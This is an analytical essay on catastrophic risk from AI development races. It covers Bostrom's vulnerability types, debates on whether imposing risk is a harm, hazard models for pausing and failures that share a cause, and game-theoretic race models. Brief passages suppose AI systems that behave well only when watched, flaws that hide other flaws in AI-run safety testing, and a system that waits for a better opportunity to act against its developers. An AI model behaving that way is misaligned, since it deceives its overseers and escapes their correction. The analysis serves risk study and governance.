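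Castle Bravissimo differs from an AI race in that its 1 percent reflects the physicists' uncertainty about a fixed fact, since either every such bomb ignites the atmosphere or none does. After ten more years of study, they would have known which. If the first test went well, a second test of the same design would carry almost no risk of this kind. In an AI race, the probability of catastrophe accumulates only to the extent that each stronger model introduces a new uncertainty. Similarly, after nine years of successful nuclear explosions, physicists still underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, which used a new lithium-based design, by a factor of 2.5.

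### Whether imposing a risk is itself damaging

Type-2b requires a great many actors who each do something slightly damaging, and an AI race has too few participants to fit well. Bostrom says that one actor becoming more cautious does basically nothing about a Type-2b vulnerability. In the worked example, however, closing one of the three labs lowers the probability of catastrophe from about 42 percent to about 30 percent.

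But the number of labs could grow, so it still matters whether training a risky model is the right kind of action. If nothing goes wrong, has the lab done any damage? Philosophers have debated a general version of this question for more than two decades. Many, following Joel Feinberg, define a harm as a setback to someone's legitimate interests.

Finkelstein (2003) argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* that a risk can be a harm. People have a legitimate interest in avoiding unwanted risks, so anyone who imposes one makes them worse off, even if the danger never materializes. If she is right, a lab that trains a dangerous model slightly harms everyone who would prefer not to face the risk. John Oberdiek argues from autonomy instead. Someone who sets a trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even from a walker who happens to go another way.

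In *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, Rowe objects that a risk by itself cannot interfere with anyone's interests. In one of his cases, Beth points a revolver at Adam, who does not notice her. She believes that one of the six chambers holds a bullet, but she has loaded a blank by mistake. The one-in-six risk exists only in Beth's mind, and Rowe argues that her belief cannot set back Adam's interests.

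In another case, Beth starts a lottery machine that holds twenty balls and will fire a loaded gun at Adam if number 13 comes up. This time the danger does not depend on what Beth believes. Rowe then imagines a perfect predictor who knows that number 13 will not come up. Someone looking after Adam's interests who knew of this prediction would pay nothing to remove the risk. Rowe concludes that the risk itself does Adam no harm.

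In *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, Stefánsson replies that the answer depends on what a probability is. He takes an objective probability to be the best judgment an ideal reasoner could make, knowing all the relevant facts that can be known. If a perfect predictor is possible, the ideal reasoner would also know that number 13 will not come up, so the probability is zero and Adam was never at risk. If no such predictor is possible, Adam may really be at risk, and Rowe has given no reason why his guardian should refuse to pay to remove the risk. Like temperature, Stefánsson argues, this kind of risk depends on facts outside anyone's mind and can make it unsafe for a person to go running, whether or not the person knows it.

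AI risk is hard to place in this debate. The 1 percent per lab-month in the example is a forecaster's judgment, much like Beth's belief about the revolver, and on Rowe's view a judgment cannot harm anyone. On Stefánsson's view, a lab might be harming billions of people or no one, depending on facts that neither the lab nor the people know. Rowe considers this a general problem for objective risks, because people usually cannot tell whether they are imposing one or how large it is.

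Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, raises a problem about the size of the harm that risk does. Suppose one person has a 50 percent chance of getting an electric shock and another has a 25 percent chance, and both get the shock. If the shock does 100 units of harm and a risk does harm in proportion to its probability, the person at greater risk has suffered 150 units and the other 125. This seems wrong, because both received the same shock. Finkelstein answers that once the shock happens, its harm absorbs the harm of the risk. Bowen finds it hard to see a principled reason why the harm of being at risk should last only when the risked event doesn't happen.

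The dominant view is still that a risk is not itself a harm, according to Zhou, who argues the opposite in *Undesirably risky affairs* on the basis of people's desires. The dominant view does not excuse a lab that takes reckless risks. Bowen holds that imposing a risk matters morally even when it harms nobody, and Rowe agrees that it can be wrong, though less wrong than if the risk were a harm.

Even if Finkelstein is right that being at risk is itself a harm, an AI race does not become a Type-2b vulnerability, because these harms do not add up to devastation. If the labs get through 54 lab-months without a catastrophe, people have been harmed by the risk, but nobody has died in a catastrophe and the economy is intact, so civilization has not been devastated by Bostrom's standard. If a catastrophe does happen, it comes from a single failure at one lab. On Finkelstein's account, the catastrophe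 absorbs the harm of the earlier risk. Without absorption, that harm adds to a disaster that would have devastated civilization anyway.

The phrase "slightly damaging" could also mean damaging on average, which would include any action that slightly raises the probability of a catastrophe. Bostrom accepts probabilistic harm under Type-2a, so accepting it under Type-2b too would be consistent. If 10,000 companies could each train a dangerous model, with a one-in-10,000 chance per company per year that the model causes a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent a year. Closing any one company would make almost no difference. The companies would have ordinary commercial motives, and the risk would come from their number, as it does with drivers and loggers in the climate example. An AI race could come to resemble this case if dangerous models became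 cheap to train.

Other harms from AI fit Type-2b easily. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) distinguishes risks to social cognition and social structure, whose impacts accumulate over time, from catastrophic and existential risks. A gradual loss of control, in which people hand one decision after another to AI systems, could also fit this type.

### Whether catastrophe is "extremely likely"

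The vulnerable world hypothesis is about devastation that is "extremely likely" by default. Bostrom's definition of Type-1 includes the same words, but his definition of Type-2a requires only that powerful actors have the ability to devastate civilization and incentives to use it. A gamble with a 99 percent chance of ending well can therefore still count as Type-2a, so an AI race could be a Type-2a vulnerability without being evidence that the hypothesis is true.

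Bostrom does not say what probability counts as "extremely likely". If the threshold is 95 percent, the cumulative hazard must reach 3. Three labs with a combined hazard of 0.03 a month would take 100 months, or more than eight years, to reach that level. Even the AI Futures Project's estimate of 75 percent for a full-speed race corresponds to less than half that hazard, and the median estimates from surveys of AI researchers correspond to far less.

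*The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends assuming, as a precaution, that a state of vulnerability will lead to a loss of control, either immediately or later. A lasting state of vulnerability would be safe only if neither misalignment nor malfunction ever set off a loss of control, which the playbook considers highly improbable. It adds that people would probably be unable to prove in advance that they were safe.

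This is a reasonable planning assumption, but it does not show that a catastrophe is extremely likely. The probability approaches 1 only if the cumulative hazard grows without limit, which it would not do if the labs' combined hazard halved every year, for example. Bostrom says that vulnerabilities can close, as when someone develops an affordable protection. Whether an AI race meets the condition therefore depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts, which nobody knows.

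### Which type fits

Type-2a with probabilistic harm is the best fit as long as only a few labs can build the most dangerous models and each would slow down if its rivals did. This holds whether or not a risk is itself a harm, and whether the total probability of catastrophe is 5 percent or 95 percent.

The race would be Type-0 if the labs had all misjudged the danger and would go just as fast under a binding agreement. It would be closer to Type-2b if thousands of companies could train a dangerous model and each contributed very little to the total risk. It would be Type-1 if people who want to cause destruction could easily use what the labs had built. More than one type could apply at once, since a Type-2a race could produce the technology for a Type-1 vulnerability.

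The comparison with bio-doom is still useful for calculating risk, because probability accumulates in the same way in both cases, but it is misleading as a guide to what to do. To prevent bio-doom, governments would have to find the few people among billions whom no penalty would deter, whereas the participants in an AI race are few, already known, and responsive to ordinary incentives. Bostrom thinks that making even a few powerful actors more peaceable could be very helpful in Type-2a cases. He writes that the "safe first strike" scenario would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

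## What counts as one chance of catastrophe

The worked example counts each lab-month as one draw, but other units are possible. If the danger comes from training a stronger model, the number of draws depends on how many such models are trained, not on how many months pass. If only the system that wins the race is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, there is one draw, however many labs compete.

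Each of these units can produce the example's total of 42 percent. If each lab trains four models in the 18 months, a 4.4 percent chance of catastrophe per model gives the same total as 1 percent per lab-month. If only the winner's system counts, that system must have a 42 percent chance of causing catastrophe. When the race changes, the units give different totals.

| Change to the race | One draw per lab-month | One draw per model trained | One draw for the winner's system |
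|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Same models, spread over 36 months | 66% | 42% | 42% |
| One of the three labs drops out | 30% | 30% | 42% |

In the table, the chance of catastrophe per draw is fixed. Under that assumption, slowing the labs down raises the total risk if risk builds up month by month, and doesn't change it if risk comes from each new model or from the winner alone. Slowing down helps mainly by giving the labs time to make each draw safer.

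### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes between state risk and step risk, which cover the first two units. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) summarizes the distinction. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as having no protection against asteroid strikes, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk is a spike of danger during or just after a risky event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. The philosopher Toby Ord calls step risk "transition risk", according to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*.

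An AI race has many steps, each with its own chance of catastrophe. Each step happens once, so its risk does not grow with time. Total step risk grows with the number of steps, while state risk grows with the number of months.

In the simplest model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then lowers the total risk by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level, unless a catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs again, and if such shocks kept happening, a catastrophe would presumably be inevitable.

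Speed matters less for step risk. If a future experiment carries the same risk whenever it takes place, doing it ten years sooner doesn't change that risk, though never doing it would remove it. Speed matters again if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace, according to a passage from a newer version that the business newsletter 2PM quotes in *Strategy* (2026). Suppose doubling the pace quadruples the monthly hazard, perhaps because researchers running more experiments at once are slower to notice trouble in any of them. The labs finish in half the time at four times the hazard, so their total risk, measured as cumulative hazard, doubles.

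In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate of technology as a whole that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This does not imply that faster AI development is safer, because their result assumes that progress brings every technology forward equally, including the protective ones.

The 2024 version has a counterexample in which protection improves with time instead. The hazard is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2, and civilization has a 14 percent chance of survival. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI safety could resemble this example if researchers need years to understand AI systems and faster progress on capabilities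 does not shorten that time.

### Gan's hazard formula

Gan's two papers on AI development combine state risk, step risk and safety research in one formula for the hazard rate at a given moment:

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S)

F is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The function h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of that capability in use.

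Ḟ is the speed at which capability is rising, and k(F) is the danger of each unit of capability gained. Their product is the step hazard per month. If a lab doubles its speed, the step hazard per month doubles, but the lab needs half as many months to gain the same capability, so the total step hazard stays the same. Because k(F) applies to capability gained, the total is also the same whether a lab makes four large upgrades or eight small ones to reach the same level. The formula leaves out the possibility that a large jump is more dangerous than two small ones.

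S is the stock of safety knowledge, meaning what researchers know about aligning, inspecting and testing models. The factor e^(−S) shrinks both kinds of hazard by the same proportion, so adding about 0.69 to S halves them. In Gan's scenario, a month of safety research at the usual rate reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

The scenario starts with S at zero and the state and step hazards at 0.00235 a month each. Without safety research, each would reach 2.82 a month by the end of a full-speed race, for a total of 5.64. Eighteen months of research raise S to about 1.55 by then, which multiplies the total by 0.21 and leaves 1.20 a month. Gan assumed the even split between state and step hazard rather than measuring it.

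### When slowing down lowers the total

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can only increase the total hazard in Gan's formula. The labs spend more months at each level of capability, which adds state hazard, and the step hazard stays the same.

When safety research is productive, a pause both adds and removes risk. It adds the state hazard of the model already in use, which Gan calls w. The risk it removes depends on A, the cumulative hazard still ahead, and on m, the knowledge that researchers gain in a month. A short pause lowers the total risk if m × A is greater than w.

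At the start of the scenario, A is 1.39 and m is 0.086, so a month's pause removes about 0.119 from the cumulative hazard and adds 0.002. This is why a year's pause at the start appears to add so little risk. As the race goes on, the model in use becomes more dangerous and less hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9 of 18, pausing adds more risk than it removes. Just before the finish, a month's pause would add about 0.57 to the cumulative hazard without reducing any later hazard, since the scenario assumes that the danger ends at the finish.

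How long pausing remains worthwhile depends on what the labs do during the pause. If they move their capability-research chips to safety research, they learn at 2.16 times the usual speed, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 16.7. If they use all their chips to serve customers, they learn at half the usual speed, and pausing remains worthwhile until month 14.8.

The benefit of slowing down a little also depends on the race's default speed, and it is smaller in a very fast race. Gan compares an 18-month race with a 9-month race that has the same 75 percent chance of catastrophe. In the 18-month race, slowing research enough to add a month cuts the cumulative hazard by 0.108 through extra knowledge and raises it by 0.026 through longer exposure. In the 9-month race, extra knowledge cuts the hazard by almost the same amount, 0.110, but longer exposure raises it by 0.064, because the same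 danger is packed into fewer months.

These results assume that what researchers learn from weak models still applies to strong ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end of the race, and safety research tripled in productivity as models improved, the best time to start a one-year pause would move from the beginning of the race to month 9.2. Pausing then would leave a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 30 percent from pausing at once.

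### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure diseases and aging. Waiting therefore carries the state risk that people now alive will die before they can benefit, while the launch carries a step risk.

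He considers only the interests of people who already exist. Suppose they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, roughly the life expectancy of someone who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. An immediate launch then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for a delay during which safety improves, it is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, and to wait, typically for less than ten years, if it is higher. The longest waits come when safety improves moderately slowly. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, so there is no need to wait longer, and if progress is very slow, waiting achieves little while people keep dying.

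How long to wait before launch depends heavily on which background risk one counts. Bostrom cites a rule from earlier work by Binder, which is to wait while the chance of a safe launch is growing proportionally faster than the background hazard. Suppose the launch has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth every year. In the first year, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80 to 82 percent, a proportional gain of 2.5 percent. A remaining life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a hazard of 2.5 percent a year, which is about equal to that gain, so the wait under this rule would be less than a year. Someone who cared only about human extinction would leave out ordinary deaths. If the background hazard of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, the wait would be nearly 30 years, until the launch risk had fallen to about 1 percent.

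In a forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that he had also planned to analyze the timing that minimizes existential risk, but left this for future work that "might never get done". The paper therefore does not settle when a society that gave great weight to future generations should launch superintelligence.

Bostrom also allows the rate of safety progress to change. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system to study, with weeks or months of very rapid progress followed by about a year of fast progress. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before deploying it.

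This seems to conflict with Gan's result that a pause near the end adds risk. Much of the difference comes from when each assumes a catastrophe can happen. Most of Bostrom's models put all the AI risk in the launch, so a finished but undeployed system is safe to study. In Gan's scenario, the strongest model stays in use during a pause and could cause a catastrophe in any month. If a lab can keep a finished system contained, Bostrom's late pause makes sense. If the system could escape or someone could steal it, part of Gan's state hazard applies even before release. Bostrom considers a milder version of this problem, in which death rates double once near-superintelligent systems exist. The best pause then becomes somewhat shorter.

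He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It would prolong the world's exposure to the AI systems that already exist. If hardware kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden and riskier jump in capability. In Gan's scenario, computing power grows in the same way, but the lab uses the growth for safety. After a year, the lab could follow its original schedule with one-eighth of its chips instead of half, and put the rest into safety research. A lab free to choose its own speed could use the extra chips to go faster, so the benefit depends on a rule that limits speed.

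### Draws that share a cause

So far, the totals for several labs have been calculated by treating the draws as independent. Suppose ten AI systems each have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 40 percent. If they are copies that either all fail or all work, the chance is 5 percent.

A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the systems share a flaw, known as a common cause, and that the flaw makes each of them fail half the time. Each system still has a 5 percent chance of failing. If the flaw exists, at least one of the ten is almost certain to fail, so the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent.

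If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a common cause makes a catastrophe less likely. Each system's own risk is the same in all three cases, but failures with a common cause tend to happen together, while independent failures are spread across more possible worlds. The effect reverses when a catastrophe requires several failures at once, as it does when there are safeguards. For example, if an AI system and the monitoring system meant to catch its failures each fail 5 percent of the time, and do so independently, both fail together only 0.25 percent of the time.

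| How the failures are related | At least one of ten systems fails | Both of two safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 0.25% |
| 10% chance of a shared flaw | 10% | 2.5% |
| All fail or all work | 5% | 5% |

If the ten systems kept their independent 5 percent risks and a shared flaw added to them, the total chance of catastrophe would be higher than 40 percent. Common causes lower the total only when they account for risk that each system would have had anyway.

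Uncertainty about the size of the risk also acts as a common cause. The worked example uses 1 percent per lab-month. If the true figure is instead equally likely to be zero or 2 percent, and is the same for every lab and month, the average is still 1 percent. But the chance of a catastrophe over 54 lab-months is 33 percent instead of 42, because there is a 50 percent chance that the labs run no risk at all. Compounding a best guess as if it were a known probability therefore overstates the total.

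Several things that AI labs have in common could tie their failures together:

- **Training methods.** If the standard way of training models sometimes produced systems that behaved well only when they were being watched, it could do so at every lab that used it. Copying has the same effect. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese labs learn from new American models, so an American flaw could reappear in a Chinese system.
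- **Tests.** Six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, as Gan notes. Common standards can remove a known flaw everywhere at once. They can also leave every lab with the same blind spot.
- **Suppliers.** Labs that buy the same chips or rent space in the same data centers could suffer from one security hole, which might let an intruder steal several companies' models.
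- **AI doing the safety work.** If a lab uses its current model to test the next one, a flaw in the first could hide the same flaw in the second. This would link one generation to the next within a single lab.

The labs also differ in ways that make their failures less likely to share a cause. They keep much of their research private, and each decides for itself when to release a model and how to guard it. A leak caused by one careless employee is weak evidence about the chance of a leak at another lab.

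Researchers can measure how dependent models' failures are by giving several models the same test cases. Two models that each fail one case in 20 would both fail about one in 400 if their failures were independent. A much higher rate would suggest that the failures have a common cause or that some cases are hard for every model, and either would have the same effect on the accumulated probability. But tests record ordinary mistakes, and how often models share those may not show how likely they are to cause a catastrophe together.

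Whether a new competitor adds another chance of catastrophe also depends on how closely the labs' risks are linked. The main version of Gan's model of competing labs divides a fixed total hazard among them, so a fourth lab working at the same pace as the others adds nothing to the total. He does this to isolate how competition changes the labs' behavior, not to estimate the physical risk. In another version, each lab has its own fixed hazard. The fixed total would be close to the truth if nearly all the danger came from a flaw that every lab shared, and separate hazards would be closer if it came from each lab's own mistakes.

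### When the draws stop

Every total so far covers a limited period. In Gan's baseline, the danger ends when AI first outperforms top human experts. One possible reason is that such a system, if still under human control, could help make its successors safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* similarly assumes that the total risk would probably stop growing once superintelligence is created, because either a catastrophe would have happened or the superintelligence could prevent all further ones.

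A falling hazard rate keeps the cumulative hazard finite only if it falls fast enough. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent divided by the number of the year, so that it is 10 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 1 percent in the tenth. The probability of catastrophe reaches 40 percent after a century and 62 percent after 10,000 years, and it keeps climbing toward 100 percent. If the hazard were instead 10 percent divided by the square of the number of the year, the probability would never exceed about 15 percent.

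The danger would end with the race only if the winning system were safe and stayed safe after changes to it or its successors. The system might seem safe only because its developers had not detected a problem. For example, it could finish the race without causing a catastrophe while waiting for a better opportunity to act against its developers, and its state hazard would continue.

The other labs can still cause a catastrophe after one lab succeeds. Suppose that one of three labs finishes safely after 18 months, while the other two carry on with a hazard of 0.01 a month each. Over the next five years, those two would together have a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Counting only the winner's system is therefore a mistake unless the winner's success also ends the danger from the other labs. That could happen if the others adopted the winner's safety methods, if the winner's system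 were able to protect the world from a dangerous rival, or if governments used the winner's lead to stop the remaining projects. Any power strong enough to stop every other project, including secret ones, would take the world out of Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition, and people could reasonably fear what else its owners would do with it.

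## How competition between labs raises the probability

Competition can raise the probability of catastrophe without adding draws, because a lab that fears losing may take more risk on each one by cutting its safety margin or working faster than it would alone. Economists and game theorists have modeled both responses. Their models differ in whose risk-taking can cause the catastrophe and who suffers from it.

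### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

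Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 2, being the strongest possible team rather than the weakest helps twice as much in the race as giving up every precaution.

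In this model, a team with no rivals would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is slower progress. All the danger therefore comes from competition.

Suppose there are three teams (n = 3), µ is 2, enmity e is at its maximum of 1, and no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its choice alone, each team sets its safety level s to µ/(en), which here is two thirds. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning rather than losing to a rival raises its expected payoff by s × e, or two thirds, so the team gains about 0.0033. But it would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now 0.01 more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by the same 0.0033. The chance of a disaster in this equilibrium is 1 − s, or one in three.

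If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses a safety level s = x/(en − e + 1), which in this example is a third of its capability. Stronger teams are therefore more careful than weaker ones. The strongest team always wins, and the average chance of a disaster is 50 percent.

If every team's capability is public, the result depends on the lead Δ that the strongest team has over the second. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. A narrower lead therefore makes the winner less safe. On average, the chance of a disaster is 53 percent.

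The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 3 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0.7% | 14% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous. More teams usually do too, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With enmity e = 0.5 and importance of skill µ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

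In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and his coauthors. The last row of the table shows how much public information can raise the risk. When skill is very important, a team that knows only its own capability gambles only if it is unusually weak, but a leader that can see a close rival gambles however strong both are. Today's labs can compare one another's released models but not unreleased ones, so their position is probably closer to the last two columns than to the first.

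Public information is sometimes safer than private information. With three teams, µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 81 percent when each team knows only its own capability and 75 percent when they know everyone's. Armstrong and his coauthors put more hope in reducing enmity and the number of teams, by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They note that secrecy about capabilities could make it harder to build trust.

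### When the cautious lab loses

Only the winner's safety level matters here, so there is a single draw, for the winner's system. The risk of that draw depends on the number of rivals, which affects how many precautions the winner takes.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.6, and each knows only its own. They choose safety levels of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, so their scores, capability minus safety, are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4. The strongest team wins, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. The other two would have had chances of 60 and 80 percent, but they never launch. If all three launched with independent risks, and a single failure were enough to cause a disaster, the chance of one would be 96 percent.

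If the strongest team insists on complete safety, its score falls to 0.5, the second team wins with 0.8, and the chance of a disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent. With a smaller increase in caution, to a safety level of 0.65, the strongest team would still have won, and the chance of disaster would have fallen to 35 percent. But it does not know its rivals' capabilities, so it can't tell how cautious it can be and still win.

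This gives a lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals an argument for staying ahead. The argument is weaker if the losing labs can still cause a catastrophe. Every lab that believes it is the most careful can also make this argument, and at most one of them can be right.

### Races with many rounds

In the model of Armstrong and his coauthors, each team chooses its safety level once. The Anh Han, of Teesside University, and several coauthors have studied races in which developers choose repeatedly, beginning with *To Regulate or Not* in 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates the basic version. Two developers race to complete W steps, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they share if they tie. A developer who plays Safe pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while one who plays Unsafe pays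 nothing and advances at a higher speed s. The chance of a disaster grows each time the eventual winner skips precautions, and it reaches p if the winner never took any.

Two safe developers split the prize after W rounds. Two unsafe ones split it s times sooner but keep it only with probability 1 − p. When the prize is much larger than the income earned along the way, the unsafe pair does better per round on average if (1 − p)s is greater than 1. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, this holds for any p below one third.

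A single developer has a further reason to play Unsafe, since an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe, Unsafe has the higher expected payoff until the chance of a disaster, p, exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but developers who copy whichever strategy has the higher payoff end up unsafe. Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed in this range.

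In these models, the risk-takers lose their winnings in a disaster and nobody else is harmed, so the 33 percent is not an estimate of how much catastrophe risk a society should accept. If a catastrophe also killed people outside the race, safety would be preferable for everyone at a far lower p.

If the prize is very distant, everyday income matters most and the problem can reverse. With the parameters that Cimpeanu and colleagues use, including a 50 percent chance that customers find out about skipped precautions and refuse the product, developers play Safe even when p is below 33 percent and Unsafe would earn both of them more. Cimpeanu and colleagues also simulated hundreds of developers in networks where a few compete with many rivals and most with only a few. Unsafe play was much less common there than in networks where everyone had the same number of rivals. This result is encouraging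 for an industry with many firms but hard to apply to a race between three or four labs.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people race for money over repeated rounds. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player in front won 100 points, or each player got 50 if they were level. Anyone who won or tied then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had made unsafe moves, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A player who finished behind kept their earnings, however many unsafe moves they had made.

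Even when the maximum risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, players have a strong incentive to play Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe get 59 points each. If one makes a single unsafe move while the other stays safe, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 10 percent chance of losing them, so the expected score is 99.4. If both always play Unsafe, each can expect only 6.8 points.

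Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the predictions that players would be more careful at a 90 percent maximum than at 60 percent, and that people who disliked risk would be more careful than others. The choices of 338 participants supported neither prediction. Unplanned analyses suggested that players responded to the state of the race instead. When a player was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent. Players who were behind tended to play Unsafe more often than players who were ahead.

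The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than this evidence. The link between race position and unsafe play was barely significant in one version of the full analysis and not significant in another. It also did not hold for players who had just played Unsafe themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading their estimates as causal. They also point out that the players risked only their own winnings, while many real safety failures hurt other people.

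The experiment illustrates how a race can select for recklessness. Winners had generally played Unsafe more often than losers, as expected when unsafe moves are faster. The player who faced the chance of a setback therefore tended to be the one who had taken more risks.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same race with two to five players. Some models could recite the rules but still lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of players, but this is weak evidence about companies because some of the models misunderstood the game.

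### Gan's race for a commercial prize

In Gan's model, every lab's work adds to the danger, whether or not that lab wins. The labs choose how fast to go instead of how safe to be. Each of three labs picks a constant share of its computing power for capability research, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

A lab that survives to the end has a business worth B, and one of the labs also wins a prize worth 3B for commercial leadership. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins it 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. The labs discount future payoffs by 3 percent a year.

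| Model | Whose risk-taking counts | Who loses in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman | The winner's | Every team |
| Han and coauthors | The winner's, or that of all who tie | Whoever took the risks |
| Gan | Every lab's | Every lab |

Gan compares the race with a common rule, under which all the labs use the research share that is best for them as a group. He also examines cases between the two.

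| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts the other labs' losses too | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may delay the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

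The first row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. He assumed that racing labs use half their computing power for research, then set the value of a head start so that labs in the model would choose to do so. The other rows follow from these assumptions and several more, such as computing power that doubles every six months. The model can therefore show how much slower the same labs would go under other arrangements, if the assumptions are right, but it cannot show that labs are racing this fast or that the danger is this large.

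Gan also gives a lower-risk case, in which the race has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe and the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent.

The labs still finish with a research share of only 0.06 percent because their computing power grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months. By the end, 0.06 percent of it is more than all the computing power they started with. If chips became scarce or governments limited their production, the common rule would be quite different.

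### Separating the prize from the risk externality

Racing labs go faster than the common rule would allow because each wants the prize and each ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the others. The second reason is a risk externality, which Gan calls a "hazard externality". He separates the two reasons by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before labs will accept it.

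Under the common rule, a month's delay lowers the prize's value to the group by only 0.25 percent, the monthly discount on future gains, because one of the labs still wins it. The labs therefore accept any month's delay at all three labs that reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025.

A racing lab that delays alone loses the same 0.25 percent of its expected gain, plus another 2.5 percent because it falls behind its rivals. The delay protects the stakes of all three labs, but the lab counts only its own. To justify delaying, it therefore needs a hazard reduction three times its 2.75 percent loss, or about 0.083. This is 33 times the reduction needed under the common rule.

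Without the contest, the racing lab's threshold would be three times 0.25 percent, or 0.75 percent. The labs would use 0.33 percent of their computing power for research, and the probability of catastrophe would be 12 percent. Removing the contest closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between the race and the common rule, so the contest seems to explain 91 percent of the gap.

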